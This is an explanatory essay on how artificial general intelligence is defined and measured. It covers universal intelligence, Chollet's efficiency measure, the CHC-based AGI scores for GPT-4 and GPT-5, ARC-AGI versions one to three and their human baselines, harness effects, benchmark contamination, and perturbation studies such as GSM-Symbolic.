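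The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. A 10-bit description gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

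Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low universal intelligence because it does extremely well in one fairly complicated environment and badly in all the others. A crude program that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would need reprogramming.

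Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. To confirm that a program is the shortest, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those keep running with no sign of stopping, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A researcher who finds a 500-bit program knows that K is at most 500, but generally can't show that it isn't 400. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition rather than a test. They compared it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although in practice they can only check for a limited number of patterns. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged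 that building one is not straightforward.

The weights are a more serious problem because they depend on K, which varies with the programming language. Changing the language shifts K by no more than a fixed amount, but a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the shift to be small for reasonable languages. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that a contrived language can put any computable agent close to the top of the scale.

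*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Preferring simple explanations is sensible when choosing between theories of one world, but it does not follow that success in simple worlds matters more. A hospital ward takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so under this weighting being a good nurse would add practically nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would do much better on their scale than some learning algorithms.

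### The efficiency of learning

Chollet argues that high skill is usually evidence of intelligence in a person, but not by itself in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. But developers can give a machine skill without this general ability to learn, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying huge numbers of examples. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations along with the right responses, and treats any new situation like the most similar one it contains. With unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game, but those examples would not help it play a different one.

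OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat some of the world's best players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some details, each task contributes the following amount to a system's score:

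skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The score is the average over a chosen range of tasks, each weighted by how much people value it. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution missing from both what the system started with and the simplest rule that fits its training.

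In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". It then has to label −0.1, and the right answer is "true". One of the simplest rules that fits the training examples, labeling only positive numbers "true", gives the wrong answer. A system that kept both examples and used the label of the nearer one would get it right. Keeping information it did not need at the time would leave it better prepared for a new case.

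For example, two systems might reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, both starting with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 units of experience, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 0.9 units, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By this measure, the second system is half as intelligent on this task, although both would score the same on a test of skill.

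Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate his score exactly either. As a practical substitute, he designed the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. To make comparisons with people fair, he wanted a test that requires only the knowledge people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist, that some pursue goals, and that small numbers of them can be counted.

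One objection to measuring intelligence by learning efficiency is that a system can be intelligent while learning nothing. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes what a system has already acquired from how efficiently it uses energy to acquire more. A deployed system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency but still has some intelligence. Similarly, a pilot may learn nothing on a routine flight, but her passengers still depend on what she learned earlier. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

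Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. He also agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when people only need a particular task done. A patient, for example, needs an accurate reading of her X-ray, regardless of how many X-rays the system was trained on. How efficiently a system learns matters more when it will face unfamiliar tasks.

### A profile of human abilities

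A third approach starts from tests that psychologists already give to people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to group the tests whose scores are most closely correlated. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence, arranges abilities in three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

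*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores two of OpenAI's models in ten domains, each worth up to 10 points.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
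| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding a hidden rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing a list, a sound or an image | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
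| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images, mental rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, sums and reactions | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's weakest domain was long-term memory storage, where it scored 0. Speed came next with 3 points, and working memory, memory retrieval and vision had 4 each. In the retrieval domain, it earned no points for avoiding invented facts. One test question is about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the correct response is that he never fought there. GPT-5 also scored 0 for adaptation. In the example test for this, a person sorts cards by a hidden rule and has to work it out from being told "right" or "wrong".

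These figures describe models from 2023 and 2025. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Developers have since replaced GPT-5 several times, so 57% is not an estimate for the models of December 2026.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, also divides thinking into ten faculties but has not yet produced a replacement figure. Its list has no separate entry for speed or mathematics, but it includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. The choice of list affects the score. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left out speed, GPT-5 would have had 54 points out of 90, or 60%.

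Burnell and colleagues put more emphasis on comparison with actual people. They propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. The profiles they published are of hypothetical systems, partly because some of the faculties lack good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched the framework in a blog post that also announced a public competition to build tests.

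One of the hypothetical systems scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which few people would do. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real proportion would be higher, though still well below half.

### Averages and weak spots

The 57% total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. If a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, the arithmetic mean of its scores is 90%, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0%.

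Both are generalised means, which are calculated by raising each score to the power p, taking the average, and raising the result to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. In the example with nine perfect scores and a zero, a p of 0.5 gives 81%. Fourati averaged the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid picking a single value. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

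The geometric mean depends heavily on how a zero score is handled. Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero with a millionth of a full score, which gave a geometric mean of 16%. A number a million times smaller would have given about 4%, and a real zero would have given 0%. The overall figure of 24% is much less sensitive, since a real zero would reduce it only to about 22%.

Fourati says his measure is more faithful than the arithmetic mean because it gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, which is closer to the roughly 10% to 18% that GPT-5 scored on a version of ARC-AGI. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests are not on the same scale. GPT-5 also got full marks in mathematics, which is not evidence that its overall score should be 100%.

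The disagreement is about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that they sometimes cannot. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. A language model can partly make up for missing memory by rereading a long record of earlier work, as a person with amnesia might use a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues think this takes a lot of computation and fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated information.

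A score of zero in one ability does not always make the others useless. The mathematician Leonhard Euler was almost completely blind for the last part of his life and remained extraordinarily productive. A score of zero for visual processing would have made his geometric mean zero, which is absurd as a measure of his intelligence. Whether a weakness matters depends on what it prevents someone from doing, which no formula for averaging scores can determine.

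### Whether a test measures what it names

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A written physics exam with very difficult English may mostly test reading. The working-memory score in the table has a similar problem. Only 2 of its 10 points are for text, and GPT-5 earned both. The other 8 are for sounds, images and combinations of the two, and GPT-5 earned 2 of them. GPT-5's low working-memory score therefore mostly reflects its trouble with images and sound, which had already lowered its scores in two other domains. Several of the speed tests also depend on seeing, hearing or moving a pointer.

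Tests designed for people also may not measure the same abilities in machines. People who can repeat a long list of digits backwards tend to be good at solving unfamiliar problems, so the digit test helps predict a person's problem-solving ability. But a simple program can reverse a million digits without being able to solve such problems. The statistical evidence behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from people, so it does not show that the same abilities are correlated in machines. GPT-5's perfect score in mathematics and zero in memory storage suggest that they are not. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some aspects of human thinking may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have useful processes that people lack.

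Human tests are still useful for machines. A test of reading contracts, for example, shows whether a system can read contracts. Examiners can infer a person's general ability from a few test results because people are similar to one another. They can't make the same inference about machines, so they have to test more of the abilities directly. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write the answer.

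Examiners also have to decide whether to test a model alone or the whole system, including any built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and users never meet the model on its own. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If the people in the comparison lack similar tools, the result is weak evidence of whose reasoning is better.

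### Contamination and measures that become targets

Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues say companies sometimes cause it on purpose, by training on material very similar to a test to raise their scores. They suggest rewording the questions, or writing different ones of the same kind, and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Burnell and colleagues want both private questions and an independent auditor.

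Even when the questions are secret, a score can become misleading once people try to raise it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. A school under pressure to raise reading scores, for example, may drill its pupils on the kinds of passages used in the exam. The scores go up without anyone cheating, but the pupils may not read novels or instructions any better.

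Chollet found the same pattern in machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often too specialised for the contest to be used on the real problem. He also thinks it explains the history of computer chess. Researchers had hoped that building a champion would require planning, learning and other general abilities, because human champions use them. Once winning became the goal, they found that programs could win through fast search, with hardly any of those abilities.

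Developers could game any measure of AGI if they competed on it. With the geometric mean, raising the weakest domain from 0% to 1% while the other nine stay at 100% would raise the overall score from 0% to 63%, so a company would have a strong reason to make a token improvement in its worst domain. With the arithmetic mean, the same improvement would add only 0.1 percentage points, so the company would do better to work on whichever domain was easiest to improve.

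Legg and Hutter pointed out that if a fixed set of tests defined randomness, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Similarly, someone could build a machine that passed a fixed set of intelligence tests without being intelligent. Their own measure, universal intelligence, is much harder to cheat because it covers every environment, but for the same reason nobody can use it to test a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the problem by defining tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that examiners can keep writing new tests. But two examiners may then give the same model different scores.

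### Whether matching people is the right goal

Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to use humans as its reference. No learning method does better than others on every conceivable problem, so any measure has to favour some problems, and the ones people care about are the only ones we know how to judge. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but would not survive on Venus. The human mind is also specialised. People are quite good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. They are almost helpless with shapes in four dimensions.

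These examples also show why an engineer might not want to copy human abilities. A machine that matched people exactly would forget names and struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers. A machine also doesn't need humanlike abilities to be economically valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues write that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. Researchers can avoid defining intelligence by using measures such as the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results.

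Comparing AI with people can also be a poor way to judge how dangerous it is. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to design a pandemic pathogen or carry out a cyberattack on a power grid could arrive before AGI as they define it. A system might have no long-term memory and an overall score of 60%, and still be better than any human expert at a skill that endangers the public.

A system could match people on every test and still be unable to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, which was Mudd's concern. In the universal intelligence measure the environment supplies the reward, and in most ability tests the examiner supplies the question, so neither tests this judgment. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, as a separate subject that needs its own tests.

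Comparing AI reasoning with human thinking requires using people as the reference, whether or not they are the right target for engineers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes why the standard is hard to set. Existing systems may trivially meet a definition that requires only good performance, while a definition that requires efficient learning on one kind of puzzle may measure little more than talent for that puzzle.

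## Tests taken by both people and AI systems

Chollet's puzzles, known as ARC-AGI, have become the most thorough direct comparison of people and AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, has released three versions since 2019. The foundation looks for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI systems can't, so AI systems' low scores on a new version are weak evidence of how they compare with people in general. How fast the scores rise afterwards is more informative.

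### Grid puzzles

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Objects might drop as if pulled by gravity, or everything might disappear except the largest shape, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Suppose that squares near the top of each first grid lie along the bottom of the second. The obvious rule is that things fall, but if a red square stays where it was in one example, the rule must be narrower. Every task has a new rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

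Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 depend heavily on who takes the test. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, two people tried all 100 tasks in a private set, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. They were probably not typical. An independent study recruited 1,729 people online, who averaged 64% on a public set of tasks. About ten people tried each task, and for 99% of the tasks, at least one person succeeded.

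Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years. Chollet wrote that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the jump to reasoning during the test, and adds that models that don't reason this way still did poorly in March 2026.

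ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one task or applied them in sequence. At its launch, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and publicly available reasoning systems scored below 10%, according to ARC Prize (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best of the 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%. Commercial models did much better, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scoring 52.9% and Google's Gemini Deep Think later reaching 85%. By March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both versions as effectively saturated, meaning the best systems scored too high for the tests to separate them.

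Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. A program can check ARC answers, so a company can have a model invent new tasks, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened, by accident or on purpose. It cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers. The prompt named neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet the model's working referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The model had clearly seen ARC data in training, though this does not show how much the data helped.

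Cognizant trained a very small model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC data, so it never learned a language. Training and answering took about four hours in total on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning unless one knows how the system was trained.

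### What "100%" meant for ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's leaderboard listed the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, which means that at least two people solved each task, or in some cases part of it, within two attempts. No one person is known to have scored 100%. The foundation tested 407 people in person in San Diego, and an average of nine or ten of them tried each task.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* calculates a more conventional average from the foundation's charts. Nine or ten people tried each of the 120 tasks used to score AI systems, and about 4.8 of them succeeded on each task, so the average person solved at most 53%. ARC Prize's website gives an average of 60%, though it is unclear which tasks this covers, and its technical paper gives 75% for a collection that includes many easier tasks. By the 53% figure, GPT-5.2 had matched the average tester, although the leaderboard still showed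 it 47 points behind humans.

The requirement of two successes also let some very hard tasks through. If only one person in nine could solve a task, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers would solve it. A designer who tried out enough such tasks would keep about a quarter of them as "solvable by humans".

But the averages may understate what people can do. The testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, on top of a fee for attending, so they could earn the most by skipping anything that looked hard. Some tasks also had more than one reasonable answer, which is partly why ARC Prize allowed two attempts.

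### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply.

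ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) described three of the games. In vc33, the player changes the volumes of several objects until their levels match certain heights. In ls20, the player carries a symbol around a map and must transform it along the way to match a target. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only the basic knowledge that Chollet's earlier puzzles relied on. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to win by luck, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier levels.

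The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, while the foundation keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder for both people and AI systems, and the foundation made them different from the public ones so that practice on the public set gives less of an advantage.

An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for each completed level is:

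level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

Suppose the human baseline for a level of vc33 is 50 actions. A system uses 100 actions, 40 to find out which clicks change which objects and 60 to carry out its plan, so it scores (50 ÷ 100)², or 25%. With 50 actions, it would have scored 100%. With 40, the formula gives 156%, but ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for several poor levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, and thinking time between them is unlimited.

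Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth and total 15. A system that plays the first four levels perfectly but never finishes the fifth scores 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. If it takes twice the baseline number of actions on each of those four levels, it scores only 17%. The total score is the average over all the games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, but the system could have scored no more than 4% on that level.

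### The people behind the version 3 baseline

Between 458 and 500 members of the public helped set the baseline (the foundation's documents differ on the number). They came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and received roughly $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had never seen the games, had one attempt at each, and did not know the test was related to AI. After about 20 minutes on a game, staff asked them to wrap it up.

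The original baseline for a level was the number of actions that the second-best human player needed. Critics objected that this compared AI systems with unusually good players, although publicity for the test referred to ordinary people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a different reason for changing the baseline. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible, so a baseline close to the best result partly measured luck. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

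The median still leaves out everyone who failed. If ten people try a level and four complete it, ARC Prize ranks those four and takes the third-best. Forum user momom2, who read the whole paper, also complained in *momom2's Shortform* that squaring the ratio penalizes slightly inefficient play too harshly and makes the score informative only near human level. This fairly describes the early results, because a system that finished every level with ten times as many actions as people would have scored 1%, almost the same as one that finished nothing.

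"Humans can solve 100%" again means that at least two people finished each game. The foundation published 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the easiest game, r11l. Only two of 14 finished bp35, although at least four others reached its last level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the same logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but momom2 independently guessed 40% to 80% from the charts in the paper. A system that scores 100% has therefore done far better than the typical tester.

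### From below 1% to GPT-6 Astra

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no frontier model scored above 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's standard | Private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard | Private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard | Public | 13.3% |
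| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's standard | Private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard | Private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Private | 99.9% |

The early models could recognize what happened on the screen but could not use it to plan. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Claude Opus 4.7 playing cd82, a game in which the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth action, the model had identified that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out that it should turn the bucket the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0%. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

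Part of the problem was the harness, the software ARC Prize used to run the test. OpenAI found that it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to reconstruct its plan from them each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries, a method it calls compaction, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled.

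Whether this was fair depends on what one wants to compare. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but software made for the benchmark is not. Such software can greatly raise scores in one game without helping in another. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built after studying three other games. In bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

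ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal software and has to select what to record for later. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also gets the memory features its developer built for it. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions human testers had, since they could remember their earlier moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

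Memory improved Astra's scores far more than extra reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% across six levels of reasoning effort in the Standard harness. In the Provider Adapter, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the effort set to "none". Most of the remaining gap in the Standard harness therefore came from the model losing track of what it had already worked out, not from being unable to work it out.

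Astra also learned the games in fewer moves than people did. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledged that this had not happened. Once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own compact algebra, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record which parts to move and in what order.

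Even the lower of Astra's two results, 62.7%, may be above the human average. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, and people find the private ones harder. The comparison is rough because nobody has published an average human score for the private games.

People and models may not have been tested under equal conditions. ARC Prize says that both received identical information, but people saw a coloured picture while the models received the same grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, limits AI systems in these games. The system it describes completed 143 of the 183 public levels, and on those it typically used 77% as many actions as the baseline. ARC Prize had ruled out perception as the obstacle because Opus 4.6 could play tr87 with the Duke harness. However, that harness let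 the model process its record of the game with code, so it may have helped with perception as well as memory. If perception is the main difficulty, the low scores of early 2026 partly measured how well language models read large grids of numbers.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI, and it repeated the warning when Astra's score was effectively perfect. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Running a shop or raising a child differs in all these ways. ARC Prize still describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

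The count of actions also leaves out prior knowledge, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account. Astra needed little experience of each game, but it had far more prior knowledge than any tester. ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data to see how many similar games it contains. Keeping the games private makes it unlikely that a system has memorised particular solutions, but it doesn't rule out the kind of mass practice that the foundation suspects with ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

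ARC Prize has not released a successor. When version 3 launched, Knoop planned to publish a new version every year up to version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). After Astra's result, the foundation said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. A human baseline for those abilities will be much harder to find than one for a 20-minute game, because most people would score zero.

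### Another test of abstract reasoning

People outscored Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 108 tasks in A2RBench, a test of abstract reasoning. Google released that model in November 2025 and has since replaced it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a slightly newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.4% on a set of games in March 2026. Astra nearly completed the same games six months later, so a human lead over a model as old as Gemini 3 Pro is a poor guide to how people and AI compare in December 2026.

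### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad has an unusually clear human baseline, because the world's best school-age mathematicians all take the same exam each year. They get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Only Google's score was official, because the Olympiad's own graders marked its model's proofs. OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its model's proofs. Both sets of proofs were public, so other mathematicians could check them. The official grading covered only the proofs, and the organisers said they could not verify how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped.

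About a tenth of the contestants won gold that year, and five got full marks. Both models failed on the sixth problem, so they were level with very strong teenagers but behind the very best. The contest's problems are new, but contestants spend years practising the methods needed to solve them.

### Expert tests that no one person could pass

Some tests are so broad or so hard that a single human score would mean very little. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. One asks for the translation of an ancient inscription, and another is about a small bone in hummingbirds. An expert on the inscription would probably know nothing about the bone. The organisers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time had failed it, so the models' low initial scores were partly a result of how the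 questions were chosen.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take specialists days. In 2025, Epoch invited about 40 mathematicians to compete in eight teams on 23 of the problems, with four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19%, and the eight teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, so whether it beat the mathematicians depends on which human score is used. ARC-AGI-2's "100%" is ambiguous in the same way. Models have become much better at mathematics since the competition, and the mathematicians might also have done much better with a week.

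### What a score can establish

A good score on an unfamiliar test can settle a question about capability. In March 2026, it was reasonable to doubt that a language model could enter a new game without instructions, work out the goal and win about as efficiently as a person. Astra's results ended that doubt for games of this kind, whatever one thinks of the baseline. They did not show that a model could do the same in an office over several months, because ARC Prize gave people at most 30 minutes per attempt.

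A bad score is harder to interpret than a good one, because it may not come from poor reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly partly because software discarded its reasoning, and many of the human failures on ARC-AGI-2 may have come from people who skipped a hard task to earn $5 on an easier one. Testers have to try to help a machine or a person succeed before concluding that they can't do something.

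A right answer also doesn't show how the test-taker found it. In a grid puzzle, a model may apply a rule about the numbers in the cells that happens to give the same result as the designer's intended rule about objects. Researchers have examined this possibility with a related set of puzzles called ConceptARC. The two rules would give different results only on a different grid.

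## Experiments that alter a problem and see whether the answer holds

Researchers can take a problem that a system solves and alter it to test how the system reached its answer. To find out which of two rules a model has applied to a grid puzzle, they can give it another grid on which the rules lead to different answers. In other experiments, the alteration shouldn't matter. A child who can work out her change from £5 after buying three apples at 40p each should also manage if the apples become pears. If she can't, she probably memorised the answer. Researchers can also make a problem gradually longer while keeping the method the same. Someone who understands long multiplication should be able to multiply six-digit numbers as well as three-digit ones, apart from the occasional slip.

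A lower score on altered questions can have several causes. If a model is right 95% of the time, its score typically varies by about two percentage points between sets of 100 questions through luck alone. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and new wording may be less clear. Researchers can reduce these problems by writing many versions of each question and testing them on people too.

### Word problems with new numbers

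In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school word problems. They took 100 problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in each template 50 times. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and a model's score varied from one new set to the next. But the strongest models lost very little. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 95% right on both the originals and the new versions.

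Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65% depending on the model. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by about 17%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

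Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The kiwi result is fair evidence for this, because a solver who pictured the fruit would not take any away. However, pupils who are used to exam questions in which every number matters may also subtract the five, and without a human baseline it is hard to know how unusual the mistake is.

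### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers made four puzzles harder in steps. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

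To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so one disk takes one move, two take three, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1. The method stays the same, so adding disks tests whether a solver that knows what to do can keep doing it.

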